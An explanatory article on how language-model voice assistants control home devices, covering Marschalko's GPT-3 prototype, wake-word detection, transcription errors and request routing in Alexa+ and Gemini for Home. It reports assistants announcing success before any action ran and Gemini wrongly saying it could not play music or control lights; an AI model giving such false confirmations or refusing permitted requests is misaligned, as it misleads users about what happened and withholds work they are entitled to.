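# Language-model voice assistants that control home devices: how they work and where they fail

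## How a spoken request becomes a device action

A home voice assistant is software that takes a spoken request, such as "turn on the kitchen light", and sends a command to a device that can carry it out. Amazon's Alexa, Google's assistants and Apple's Siri do this through phones and smart speakers (loudspeakers with microphones and a network connection). Since 2023, developers have increasingly used large language models to work out what the person wants done. A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text and produces new text in response to the text it receives. Because the model handles only text, ordinary software turns the speech into text for the model, then turns the model's output into a command that the device accepts.

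Most of these systems work in much the same way. The speaker listens for a wake word, the phrase (such as "Alexa") that makes it start sending or processing speech. Speech recognition turns the recorded sound into text. The system then determines the request type, which may be a command, a question about the home, a general question, or something too unclear to act on. In larger products, a router, the component that decides which program or model handles a request, may do this before the main model receives anything. Software then fills in a prompt template, which is fixed text with blanks for the request and for facts about the home. Those facts are part of the context, which is everything the model gets besides the request: devices, rooms, states, the time, earlier conversation, and stored preferences. The model returns a command or a question, software executes the command, and the speaker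 reports the result. Real products merge some of these stages. The small system this section examines determines the request type and chooses what to do in a single call to the model.

### Intents and slots

Older assistants interpreted a request by matching it to one of several kinds that their designers had listed in advance, called intents. The details that vary from one request to the next went into slots. In "set the bedroom to 21 degrees", the intent is something like "set temperature", and the slots hold "bedroom" and "21". *Spoken Language Understanding for Conversational AI* (2022) describes intent detection as mapping the whole sentence to one of a finite set of classes, and slot filling as attaching a label to each word in it.

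Alexa is the best-known example. *Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) describes the toolkit with which Amazon let outside developers add voice-controlled functions, or "skills", to the assistant. It compares an intent to a function in a program and the slots to that function's parameters, so understanding a sentence means choosing the function and filling in its parameters. The developer supplied sample phrases for each intent. In an example from Amazon's *Create Intents, Utterances, and Slots*, the intent is PlanMyTrip and one of the phrases is "i want to visit portland", in which the developer then replaces the city with a slot called toCity. Statistical models generalized from the samples to wordings the developer had not thought of, but they could not add new intents. By November 2017, the list of intents covered more than 25,000 skills.

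Home Assistant, open-source software that runs a smart home from a computer inside it, still offers a stricter version of the same design. Its built-in interpreter compares the request with sentence templates. Home Assistant's *Talking to Assist* gives the template `(light up|illuminate) [<the>] {area}`, where the round brackets hold alternatives, the square brackets hold optional words, and the curly brackets stand for any room name in the house. A matching request, such as "Illuminate the kitchen", yields an intent and its details, which software can pass along in a few lines of JSON, a plain text format made of named fields and values. The example in Home Assistant's *Firing intents* contains little more than the intent HassTurnOn and the device name "Kitchen Light". Home Assistant's *Built-in intents* lists about two dozen intents, including ones for lights, timers, vacuum cleaners and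 music.

Templates handle ordinary speech poorly because a small change in wording can stop a sentence from matching, as Home Assistant tells its users. The person then hears "Sorry, I couldn't understand that". An advantage of the design is that when it fails, it mostly does nothing, and its replies are accurate, though annoying. If the sentence matches a template but no device has the name in it, the assistant says it is not aware of any such device. If the device exists but is not an exposed device (one that the owner has allowed the assistant to see and control), the assistant says that instead.

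In a comparison using Xiaomi's data, general-purpose language models were more accurate than a rule-based system overall, but not for every device. *MiCU* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) tested both on about 9,000 hand-labelled commands from the user logs of Xiaomi, which runs one of China's largest smart-home platforms. The rule-based system, which matches the names of devices, properties and rooms, got 66.3% right. DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose model given worked examples and detailed guidelines in its prompt, got 73.1%, and a much smaller model trained on Xiaomi's own smart-home data got 94.6%. The results varied by device when the task was to predict the right action. For lights, the rules scored 73.0% and the best general-purpose model, GPT-4o, scored 50.8%. For air conditioners, the rules scored 30.0% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 68.0%. The general-purpose models tested are old by the standards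 of late 2026, so the newest ones would probably do better.

The specialised model also needed fewer corrections than the old rules in live use. For a week, Xiaomi sent half of its traffic to each and counted how often people corrected the chosen action by hand. The rate was 4.16% with the rules and 2.59% with the model.

### Marschalko's prototype

In January 2023 a web developer named Mate Marschalko published a Medium post and a video showing how he had used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, in place of Siri to interpret requests to his home. His system is a small but complete example with four parts. Siri heard the request and spoke the reply. Shortcuts, Apple's app for combining actions without programming, ran the sequence of steps. GPT-3 interpreted the request over the internet. HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling home devices, operated the lights and heating. The project took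 him about an hour, according to Yanko Design's *Integrate ChatGPT into Siri to make your Apple voice assistant 100x smarter*.

Marschalko used OpenAI's programming interface, not its chat product, though much of the press coverage called the model ChatGPT. Another developer adapted his shortcut within days, and the raw reply printed in cri.dev's *OpenAI iOS Shortcut* (2023) includes the model name text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model that continued whatever text it received. There was no separate channel for commands, so Marschalko had to get the model to write anything he wanted software to execute as text.

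He did that with a long prompt in plain English, which he said was all the programming it needed. According to Gizchina, the prompt began with the types of request, then gave the format of the reply, and ended with a detailed description of the house and the devices in each room. 9to5Mac's *Siri GPT-3 combo aims to create a truly smart voice assistant* (2023) quotes him as saying he also gave the model the time and location and asked it to behave like a sentient AI that would give advice even on personal questions.

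The prompt set out four request types:

- A command changes something in the home, such as a light or a thermostat.
- A query asks about the state of the home, for instance the temperature of a room or of the oven.
- An answer covers everything conversational, from recommendations to general knowledge. Disotto, in *Someone made a GPT-3 and Siri brainchild*, mentions a request for things to see on a short walk, to which the assistant replied with sights in St Albans, where Marschalko was.
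- A clarify reply asks the person to repeat or rephrase, and the model was to use it when a request fitted none of the other types.

Answering a query can require information that isn't in the prompt. Marschalko mentions including the time, the location, the rooms and the devices, but a list of devices does not contain the temperature of the oven. To answer properly, the shortcut would have to fetch the reading from HomeKit after the model had worked out which reading the person meant. Some later systems put a state snapshot, a copy of device states taken at one moment, into the prompt. Others let the model make a live query, a call during the request that reads the current state.

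The reply came back as JSON with six fields. For the request in his demonstration, about a dark office, the fields held the following.

| Field | Value in the reply | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| `action` | `command` | the request type, which determined what the shortcut did next |
| `location` | `office` | the room |
| `target` | `light` | the device within the room |
| `value` | `on` | the new setting |
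| `comment` | "Turning the light on for you." | a sentence to speak aloud |
| `scheduleTimeStamp` | empty | the time for a delayed command |

Shortcuts then worked through a series of if-else statements, according to Marschalko's explanation, quoted in iPhone in Canada's *Siri Hacked to Sound Smart with ChatGPT's Brain* (2023). If the action was a command, the room was the office and the target was the light, the shortcut switched the office light to the given value. If the action was an answer, it only spoke the comment. Only the model was flexible, and the part that controlled the devices was as rigid as an older assistant. Such a shortcut needs a branch for every case it is supposed to handle, so a sensible reply from the model can match none of them.

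Each request cost about $0.014. Marschalko attributed this to the length of the prompt, and OpenAI's prices support his explanation. In March 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* announced a price of $0.002 per thousand tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) and described it as ten times cheaper than the company's existing GPT-3.5 models. At the older price of roughly $0.02, $0.014 buys about 700 tokens. The exchange that cri.dev printed, "How are you?" and its reply, used only 19 tokens. Nearly all of the money therefore went on resending the same instructions and description of the house with every request. A household making fifty requests a day would have paid around $21 a month, or about a tenth of that at the new price.

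The other drawback was that each reply took a few seconds. *How One Developer Combined the Mind of ChatGPT* (2023) points out that this wait was edited out of the video. By comparison, Xiaomi's specialised model answers in 173 milliseconds on average.

### One request from start to finish

In the request that most of the coverage quoted, Marschalko told Siri he had noticed that he was "recording this video in the dark in the office" and asked whether it could do something about that.

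Before saying those words, he had to activate Siri and say the name of the shortcut, "Okay Smart Home", because Siri would otherwise have tried to handle the remark itself. The shortcut then recorded the request and turned it into text, without yet interpreting it. In cri.dev's adaptation, a standard Shortcuts step called Dictate Text does this.

The shortcut then joined the sentence to the long prompt and sent both to OpenAI. The model had to infer most of the command. The speaker had named the room and said it was dark, but had not said "light" or "on". The request to do something about "that" made sense only with the sentence before it. A template such as Home Assistant's could not match this wording, which contains neither the verb nor the noun it looks for. GPT-3 returned an office light and the value "on", and it classed the remark as a command, although a complaint about the dark could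 just as well be small talk.

The reply came back as a string inside a larger package, so the shortcut had to extract the string and read it as JSON. The if-else statements matched "command", "office", "light" and "on", then HomeKit turned on the office light and Siri spoke the comment.

GPT-3 wrote "Turning the light on for you" in the same reply as the command, before anything had happened to the light. The prototype didn't send the result of the command back to the model, so the sentence would have been the same even if the bulb had been unplugged.

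In another of Marschalko's examples, he said that his wife was driving home and would arrive in 15 minutes, and he asked for the outside lights to come on just before she parked. The model correctly worked out the clock time for the timestamp field from the time in the prompt. Its comment said the lights would be on "by the time your guest arrives", but calling his wife a guest had no effect because only the other fields controlled anything. He also asked the model to set the bedroom to whatever temperature would help him sleep, and it set the thermostat to 19°C. The 9to5Mac writer, who prefers 16°C, thought that too warm. A template could not have handled such an open request. But the temperature was the model's guess about his comfort, and the command sent to the thermostat looked exactly like one for a temperature that a person had chosen.

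A chain like this can break at every link:

- The speaker can miss the activating phrase, or react to a similar phrase that nobody meant for it.
- Speech recognition can write down the wrong words, for example "dock" for "dark", and every later step then works from the error.
- The model can give the request the wrong type (a misclassification), so that a complaint about the dark gets a sympathetic remark and no light.
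- The prompt can leave out a device that the request depends on.
- The prompt can also contain stale context, which was true when somebody recorded it and is no longer true when the model uses it.
- The model can choose the wrong room, the wrong device or the wrong value.
- An infeasible request, one that nobody could carry out because, say, the device does not exist, can produce a command anyway.
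- The model can guess where it should have asked a question, or ask where the request was plain.
- The reply can contain a missing field or a stray word, and the software then cannot read it.
- The command can be correct and never reach the device, because the network is down or someone has switched the lamp off at the wall.
- The speaker can announce success when nothing happened, which is a false confirmation.

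Several of these failures look the same to the user. Someone who hears a cheerful reply but sees no light come on cannot tell whether the fault lay in the prompt, the branch or the bulb. Some of these failures barely existed in the older design, where a request that matched nothing produced an apology and no action.

### From the prototype to current assistants

All of this is now history, and it became history quickly. In the very month that Marschalko published his shortcut, Home Assistant also connected its own assistant to Siri through Shortcuts, as Home Assistant's *Year of the Voice* (2023) records. The front end was the same as his and the interpreter behind it was the template matcher, so for a while an enthusiast could set up either design on the same phone. (Home Assistant's users can now choose a language model for the interpreting as well.)

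Five months later, OpenAI made a larger change. Marschalko had requested the reply format in English and relied only on the model's general tendency to follow instructions. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced a dedicated mechanism. The developer gives the model a schema, a formal description of the available functions and the argument values they accept. OpenAI had trained its new models to detect when a request needs one of those functions and to return JSON that fits the schema. This reply is a tool call, a structured instruction that names a function and its arguments for software to execute. Tool calls replaced the hand-written format and much of the parsing. Willison's *OpenAI*, a short note on the release, described the next step, in which the developer's code runs the function and passes the result back to the model. The model can then write its confirmation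 after the function has run, which Marschalko's could not.

OpenAI claimed only that developers would get structured data "more reliably", and its caution was justified. Three years later, *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of language models on smart-home tasks, still recorded tool calls with required arguments missing. In the part of the test where models act in a simulated home, these calls made up 39.7% of the categorised errors for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 23.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.5% for GPT-5.4. These figures are shares of each model's errors, not failure rates. OpenAI's announcement also advised developers to ask the user for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, such as sending an email, posting online or making a purchase. Unlocking a door seems to require the same confirmation.

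The main commercial assistants have since moved to language models: Amazon with Alexa+, Google with Gemini for Home, and Apple with Siri AI. Apple, whose speakers and software the prototype used, was the last of the three to move. Its HomePod mini 2 speaker went on sale on October 30, 2026 without Siri AI, which Apple promised for a later update (MacRumors, *Apple Says HomePod Mini 2 Won't Support Siri AI Right Away*, 2026). The feature arrived in test versions of Apple's software at the start of December (Morgan, *Apple's HomePod mini 2 now has Siri AI*, 2026). The original HomePod mini will not get Siri AI (Christoffel, *Apple confirms Siri AI is not coming to the original HomePod mini*, 2026).

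### An example home

The examples from here on use one invented house. It has a smart speaker in the kitchen and a living-room light on a dimmer, currently at 40%. Two lamps, one in the study and one in a bedroom, are both named "desk lamp" because two people set them up at different times without checking each other's choice of name. The front door has an electronic lock, and the oven and heating are also connected.

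A design like Marschalko's can go wrong even in a house this small. If someone in the kitchen says "turn off the desk lamp", the request is clearly a command, so a rule that allows clarification only for requests of no recognisable type will not apply, and the model will fill in a room even if it has no basis for choosing one. The response to "make the living room a bit brighter" depends on the recorded brightness of 40%. If someone has since turned the dimmer up to 80% by hand, a command for 50% will make the room darker. "Is the front door locked?" is a query, and misclassifying it as a command would send an instruction to the lock. Mistakes with the oven may need correcting sooner than mistakes with the heating.

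In *Trail*, Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026) ran a small experiment in a similar home, with a light and a thermostat in the living room, a light on the balcony and a lock on the front door. They gave seven requests to three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models small enough to run on a computer in the house. The models should have refused "Turn off the light", since there were two lights, but all three turned off the one in the living room. When asked to turn on a bedroom air conditioner that did not exist, the largest model wrote a command for it anyway, and the two smaller ones changed the living-room thermostat instead. For "good night, secure the front door", the largest model wrote a command to unlock the door, followed by one to lock it.

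Masood and colleagues draw a distinction from this that applies well beyond small models. Software can catch a command for a nonexistent air conditioner, or a brightness of 150%, by checking it against the list of devices and the values they accept. This check does not help with the living-room light or the two desk lamps, where the command is valid but it is unclear whether the person meant that lamp.

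## Hearing the request correctly

Checking a command against the device list also misses most hearing errors. If someone says "turn off the oven" and speech recognition transcribes it as "turn on the oven", the command still names a real device and a setting it accepts. The assistant must decide whether someone said the wake word, when the request ended and which words it contained before the model receives any text. An error in any of these decisions can give the model a sensible sentence that nobody said to it.

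### The wake word

A wake-word detector scores each short stretch of sound for its resemblance to the wake word, and the speaker wakes when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false activations, in which the speaker wakes though nobody said the wake word, but the speaker also misses the real wake word more often. ESPHome's *Micro Wake Word* describes a detector for home-built speakers, and the owner can set its threshold. In the sample settings for the phrase "okay nabu", the detector averages its last five scores and wakes the speaker when the average passes 0.97 out of 1.

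Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, broke into the software of an Amazon Echo and found that its threshold for detecting the wake word was 0.57, dropping to 0.43 while the speaker was playing music or in a call. When a sound passed the threshold, the Echo began sending audio to Amazon, where a larger detector checked for the wake word again. If that detector didn't find it, the Echo stopped sending audio, but it had already uploaded a second or two.

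They also played thirteen 24-hour samples of English television, news and other speech to 11 speakers in a soundproof room, then replayed each suspected false activation ten times to confirm it. The speaker set to "Alexa" reacted to 99 sounds that were not its wake word, or about eight per day of continuous speech. Google's speaker reacted to 16, Apple's to 8 and Microsoft's to 197. Typically, the speakers mistook phrases like "a lesson" for "Alexa" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". For most wake words, about half of these sounds also passed the check in the cloud. The speakers ran software from 2019 and 2020, and at least some detectors have improved since. One Home Assistant user reports in *About making inexpensive models smarter by providing tools and context* that Amazon's speakers no longer wake by mistake at all, though that is one household's impression.

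Recent studies tend to set a limit on false activations and then count the misses. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026) allows at most 0.5 false activations per hour, and *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* (2025) compares detectors at 0.1 per hour. Over a full day of constant speech, those rates would produce 12 and about two false activations, respectively. microWakeWord, the open-source project behind ESPHome's detector, reported in 2024 that its default settings gave at most 0.16 per hour on recordings of dinner parties.

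Noise makes the trade-off much worse. In the laboratory recordings of *Multichannel Keyword Spotting*, when the noise was ten times as powerful as the voice, the detector missed 26.7% of wake words using the unprocessed microphone signal and 0.1% after noise cancellation. When the noise was a hundred times as powerful, it missed 95.3% using the unprocessed signal and 16.8% after noise cancellation.

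### The end of the request

The assistant usually waits for a pause to decide that a person has finished speaking. Waiting too long makes every reply slow. Steady background noise can also keep the assistant listening indefinitely. In *Stop word for Voice Assist*, Carl describes covering the microphone with his fingers after each command so that his speaker would stop listening and act.

If the assistant doesn't wait long enough when someone pauses, it cuts them off, and the first half of a request is often a valid command by itself. If "Turn off the oven in ten minutes" is cut off after "oven", the assistant turns the oven off immediately. People also correct themselves after a pause. *Audio2Tool* (Pahwa, Beedu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on requests such as "Set an alarm for 7... wait, make it 8". If the recording ended at the pause, the assistant would set the alarm for 7.

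Cut-off recordings do not seem to be rare. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) uses 3,667 interactions with a commercial voice assistant. Annotators marked 373 of the 2,358 intended requests as cut off. The share may be different in ordinary use, since the dataset contains a lot of difficult audio.

### Word error rate

The standard measure of speech recognition is word error rate. It counts the words that the software replaced, left out or added, and divides the total by the number of words the person said:

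word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Word error rate counts every wrong or missing word equally, whether or not the mistake changes the command. If someone says "turn off the oven" and the software writes "turn on the oven", one of the four words is wrong. The error rate is 25%, and the assistant would turn the oven on. If someone says "please could you turn the oven off" and the software writes "could you turn oven off", two of the seven words are missing. The error rate is higher, at 29%, but the command is still to turn the oven off.

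The word error rate, averaged over many requests, doesn't show which words were wrong. If the software gets ten words wrong in 250 four-word commands, or 1,000 words in all, the rate is 1% whether the ten are all "the" or are all room names, device names or "off".

*When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (Wang, Su and Xiong, 2026) tested how much it matters which words are changed in the text of a spoken request, by checking whether a model still produced the right tool call. Changing numbers or negations lowered accuracy by 21.9 to 25.7 percentage points. Control edits to the same sentences, with the same number and kind of changes, lowered it by 1.4 to 2.9 points. With real speech recognition on 594 requests, the share of entirely correct calls fell from 82.3% to between 71.9% and 74.9%, depending on the recogniser.

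### Differences between speakers

The average error rate also masks large differences between groups of speakers. According to *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), Koenecke and colleagues found in 2020 that five commercial recognisers got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) found smaller differences in recordings from the Pacific Northwest of the United States. Apple's recogniser got 24% of words wrong for African American speakers and 14% for white speakers, Google's got 26% and 16%, and Amazon's got 9% and 7%.

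Larger models and more data have so far not reliably closed the gap between accents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that produced the most errors. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. For some minority accents, the error rate rose by as much as 65 points from one generation of systems to another. One likely reason is that developers rarely test for accents. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the systems' own technical reports considered them.

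In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine speech recognisers on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences, which removed differences in vocabulary. All nine had their highest error rate for Black speakers. The most accurate one got 8.5% of words wrong for Black speakers, three times the 2.8% for white speakers. Requests called across a kitchen are probably harder to recognise than read sentences, whoever is speaking.

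Ginjala and colleagues also found that the large version of Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, did worse on Indian accents than the small version because it added words nobody had said. In one case "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". Such errors matter a great deal for an assistant because the wrong text can be fluent and give no sign of a mistake.

### What a language model does with misheard text

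If speech recognition transcribes "turn off the oven" as "turn off the of in", a template matcher fails. A language model with the device list in its prompt can probably work out that "of in" means the oven. It is much less likely to catch the error if the transcript says "turn on the oven", because that is a plausible command.

Language models do not correct every transcription error, even when the request is simple. In *Audio2Tool*, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters chose the right function for 85.6% of short, direct commands when it received the true text, but for only 78.1% when it received Whisper's transcripts. For indirect requests such as "I'm freezing", accuracy fell from 26.8% to 17.6%. Stronger models than the small open ones in *Audio2Tool* might correct more errors, but they cannot recover information that the transcript has lost. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken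 QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) found that recognition errors hurt four models to a similar degree, although some of the models were much better at answering questions. Warning the models about transcription errors changed the share of exactly correct answers by between −3.5 and +0.6 percentage points.

Trying to repair a transcript can also make it much worse. *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) describes asking GPT-4 to correct transcripts with as few changes as possible. The helpful corrections were small, but when GPT-4 made a transcript worse, it had often written a long passage with little relation to the original.

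The same ability to find a meaning in almost anything is a problem when nobody has made a request. The forum thread *Voice Assistant with M5Stack Atom Echo echoes without wake word being used* is about a small speaker that kept responding without its wake word, even in the middle of a quiet night. In one case Home Assistant's template matcher replied that it was not aware of "any area called human beings and the start of the sun", and nothing in the house changed. *About making inexpensive models smarter* describes a setup where a language model interpreted such text, and it once turned off the lights and started the robot vacuum.

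Home Assistant also offers Speech-to-Phrase, a recogniser that accepts only predetermined phrases instead of transcribing open speech (Home Assistant, *Next iteration of our Voice Assistant is here*, 2025). This makes it unlikely to invent text, but also unlikely to recognise a request like "do something about the dark".

### Telling the model to ignore stray speech

Some Home Assistant users try to handle false activations in the prompt. *About making inexpensive models smarter* describes a prompt that told the model false activations happen and that it should answer with a single space if the text made no sense or did not sound meant for it. This helped a lot, but the first version was unreliable because it did not explain how to tell false activations from real requests, and the model sometimes gave odd replies to real questions. In *My Journey to a reliable and enjoyable locally hosted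 voice assistant*, the single space made the speaker emit static. Without a working instruction, that user's model ended every reply to a false activation with a question, which made the speaker listen again and created a loop. A user in *Can you configure voice assistant to not say anything* has the model say "Cancelled", which is "not perfect" but makes it less chatty.

An instruction like this works best when the transcribed text is nonsense. It does little when a television character says "turn off the lights", because a resident might say the same thing. It can also make the assistant ignore real requests that are short, odd or badly transcribed, and these come more often from people whose speech the recogniser handles poorly.

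Saraswat and colleagues at Samsung measured the trade-off on their 3,667 interactions, of which 1,309 were unintended. They gave Qwen3-14B each transcript and descriptions of the sound and the situation, and asked whether the person had meant to speak to the assistant. The assistant would ignore the speech only if the model was confident enough that the activation was unintended.

| Confidence required | Unintended activations caught | Clear real requests blocked | Noisy or otherwise difficult real requests blocked |
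|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 55% | 6% | 21% |
| 0.90 | 25% | 3% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 3% | 0% | 0.2% |

None of these settings looks good for a home. The strictest lets nearly everything through, and the loosest still misses almost half of the unintended activations while blocking a fifth of the difficult requests. Adding a memory of mistakes, inferred from users' behaviour such as saying "stop" or repeating a command, raised the share of unintended activations caught at 0.90 to 41% and cut the share of difficult requests blocked to 7%. The test included some of the interactions the memory had learned from, so the improvement for a new user may be smaller. A model following a home user's one-paragraph instruction has only the text to work with and probably does worse.

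The sound of an utterance can help show whether it was meant for the device. *Device-directed Utterance Detection* (Mallidi, Maas and colleagues, 2018) describes how Amazon's researchers combined sound with the transcript to detect this. At Apple, Wagner, Churchill and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Approach to Device-Directed Speech Detection with Large Language Models*, reduced the error rate by up to 39% compared with text alone. Earlier conversation also helps. In *Device-Directed Speech Detection for Follow-up Conversations Using Large Language Models*, Rudovic, Dighe and colleagues (2024) gave a model the previous request and the recogniser's uncertainty, and cut false alarms by 20–40% with wrongly rejected requests held at 10%.

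### Recognising voices and listening without a transcript

Many assistants can also recognise who is speaking by comparing the voice with stored profiles. In the products that Schönherr and colleagues studied, this feature selected the right person's music or calendar but did not affect whether the device woke. A similar voice or a recording could pass this check, so it is a weak safeguard for a door lock.

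A model that takes audio directly could in principle use the speaker's voice, tone and distance when deciding what to do. Test results so far are mixed. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives examples in which such a model understood a request that a speech recogniser had garbled. In another example, the recogniser transcribed the request correctly and a language model got every detail right from the transcript, but the direct-audio model chose the right action and replaced "rap" with "rock". A similar error in a home could make the assistant choose the wrong lamp.

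*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared models that process audio directly with pipelines that pass a Whisper transcript to the same language model. When Ultravox, a direct model, and its matching pipeline both put a news story under the wrong topic, the wrong topic was the same 96% of the time. Billa found that the direct models largely form a transcript internally and depend on it. With background chatter as loud as the speaker, Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on a sentiment test fell by 10.2 points, compared with 2.6 for the best pipeline. Gemini 2.0 is several generations old, so this result may not hold for current models.

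*Audio2Tool* comes closer to home control, with synthetic voices giving commands for cars, homes and wearable devices. On short commands, the best direct model chose the right function 92.4% of the time and the best pipeline 87.9%. When a second voice in the background also gave a command, the pipeline did better, scoring 50.5% to the direct model's 41.7%. This is surprising, because the transcript gives the pipeline no obvious way to tell the voices apart.

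Researchers have only recently begun to test properly whether assistants stay silent when they should. *Duplex-MPE* (2026) points out that one line of spoken-dialogue tests expects a response to every item, so a model gets no credit for staying quiet. *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (2026) includes 395 recordings in which one voice says two things, one to the assistant and one to a person nearby, and the model should act only on the first. In *HiThink Turn* (2026), Gemini Live correctly carried on without responding in 99% of the tests where the user turned to talk to someone else, but in only 30% of those with other people's speech in the background.

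## Sorting requests and choosing what handles them

Once an assistant has the text of a request, it must work out what kind of request it is and which program should handle it. "Turn off the living-room light" and "how long should I roast a chicken?" need different information and different software, and the first hardly needs a language model. Some assistants try a phrase matcher first and pass on only the requests it cannot parse. Others use a router to choose among several models and services. The simplest design gives every request to one model, which sorts it and responds in a single step.

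### Trying the phrase matcher first

According to Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home*, its template matcher, Assist, tries every request first by default and passes only those it cannot match to the language model the owner has set up. Assist can handle "Turn on the kitchen light", while "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" would go to the model. Because a failed match sends the request to the model, nobody has to write separate sorting rules.

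The main benefit is speed. Suppose, for illustration, that every request spends 0.3 seconds in the matcher and that 20% of requests then need 3 seconds more in a model:

average wait = 0.3 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.9 seconds

Sending every request straight to the model would take 3 seconds each time. With the matcher, four requests in five take 0.3 seconds and the fifth takes 3.3, slightly longer than going straight to the model. The average wait is 0.9 seconds, but it would be 2.1 seconds in a household that speaks more loosely, so that 60% of its requests need the model. On these figures, the matcher saves time on average as long as it passes on fewer than 90% of requests.

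Home Assistant has also shortened the wait for spoken answers by starting to speak as soon as the model has written its first few words. When someone asked a small local model for a long story, speech synthesized in the home began after 0.56 seconds instead of 5.31. This does little to speed up commands such as turning on a lamp, because software generally cannot run a command until the model has finished writing it.

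A follow-up can go to a different handler from the request it depends on. If Assist adds milk to the shopping list and the person then says "Add rice", the model may receive the second request without the first, which it needs to interpret "Add rice" correctly. Home Assistant therefore shares Assist's most recent commands with the model.

The rule also treats every match as correct. If the speaker wakes by mistake and a line from the television fits a template, Assist acts on it. Prompting the model to ignore stray speech doesn't help, because the sentence never reaches the model.

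### Alexa+ and its experts

Alexa+ relies much more on models to sort requests. Amazon (2025) uses the term "expert" for a group of systems, capabilities, instructions and APIs (functions that one program lets another call) that handles requests for a particular kind of task, such as controlling the home, booking restaurants or playing music.

In Amazon's accounts, choosing which expert carries out a request is separate from choosing which language model interprets it. Amazon described a routing system that matches each request to a model, including its own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude, and balances accuracy against speed. Daniel Rausch, who runs Alexa, says in *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era* that it uses more than 70 models. An Amazon spokesperson told NBC Miami in early 2025 that Nova had handled over 70% of conversations in the previous four weeks. Amazon does not appear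 to have published the router's rules for choosing a model.

*AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatic transcript posted by Kazuya, covers a talk by Amazon staff in which the engineer Luu Tran works through a request about a dog: "Let me know when Daisy doesn't get fed by noon". A model first chooses an expert, and the notification, reminder and calendar experts are all plausible. It then chooses one of that expert's functions, works out which parameters the function needs, and finds a value for each.

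Tran thinks the first choice is probably the hardest and most important, because a mistake there is very difficult to recover from. The later steps can choose only from what the selected expert offers. For example, if the model picks the calendar to find out whether the dog has eaten, and the calendar has no function for watching a camera, the later steps can't check. Errors also compound. If each of the four choices were right 98% of the time, independently of the others, only about 92% of requests would be handled correctly.

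The older Alexa left part of this problem to users, who had to name the handler themselves by saying "Alexa, ask [skill name] to [do something]" (All Things Distributed, *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces*, 2025). Amazon now promises developers, in *Build for Alexa+*, that customers can reach a service without knowing its name. The model then needs other information about what each service does. Yoshitake's *New developer tools to build LLM-powered experiences with Alexa* (2023) presented tools for an earlier version that had a field for this, with text such as "Use this to book restaurant reservations". A vague description could therefore send requests to the wrong service, even if the right one worked perfectly.

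Amazon's engineers first tried to improve accuracy by putting examples of correct function calls in the prompt. This helped initially, but they kept adding examples as they found bugs. Eventually accuracy fell, and they had to remove many of them. The list of lights in the house caused a similar problem. A model needs the list to handle "turn on the lights", but including it made the model worse at handling requests to play music.

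A good reason to sort a request before filling in the rest of the prompt is that software can then include the list of lights only when it matters. But sorting is harder without the device list. If someone has named a lamp "Moonlight", the sorter has no information showing that "put on Moonlight" refers to the lamp and not a song.

Several of the methods that Tran describes for making Alexa+ faster affect the sorting too:

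- The system starts gathering information, such as the device's time zone, as soon as it hears the wake word.
- It can start choosing an expert before the sentence is over, since "let me know when" already suggests a reminder.
- In production, the models do not write out their reasoning before they choose, because generating text takes far longer than reading it.
- Engineers combined small functions into larger ones, so that a request needs fewer calls to a model. Tran says this had by far the most impact.

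Amazon also runs a fast model and a more accurate one at the same time, and starts work on the fast model's choice before the accurate one has finished. As another illustration, suppose the fast model chooses an expert in 0.3 seconds, the accurate one takes 1.2 seconds, and the expert then needs 1 second. Waiting for the accurate model takes 2.2 seconds in total. Starting early takes 1.3 seconds when the models agree and 2.2 when they do not, or about 1.4 on average if they agree nine times in ten. As Tran points out, the early work has to be harmless or reversible in case the fast model's choice is wrong. For example, the assistant could check early whether the front door is locked, but not unlock it.

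### What Google and Apple have disclosed

Google has published less about how Gemini for Home, its language-model assistant for speakers and displays, sorts requests. According to 9to5Google's *This is Gemini for Home and the redesigned Home app*, Google rebuilt its whole smart-home architecture for the assistant. Language models struggle to produce the same action every time, as people expect when they switch on a light, and Google's team spent a lot of time on this problem.

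The best clues to how Google handles simple requests are in its release notes (Google, 2026), which it produces with Gemini's help and warns may need correcting. In April 2026, Google streamlined how it recognises device commands, which made controlling lights or plugs up to 1.5 seconds faster. In November, *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that Google had finished rolling out its speed improvements for common home commands. These changes sound like a separate, faster route for simple requests, but Google does not explain whether it uses a phrase matcher, a smaller model or just a shorter prompt.

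Google also lists sorting errors that it has reduced, but gives no rates. Gemini sometimes treated a new command as a follow-up to the last one and asked unnecessary questions. It also wrongly said it could not do certain things, such as play music or control lights. Other home commands could interfere with routines, which are sets of actions that a person starts with a phrase like "I'm home".

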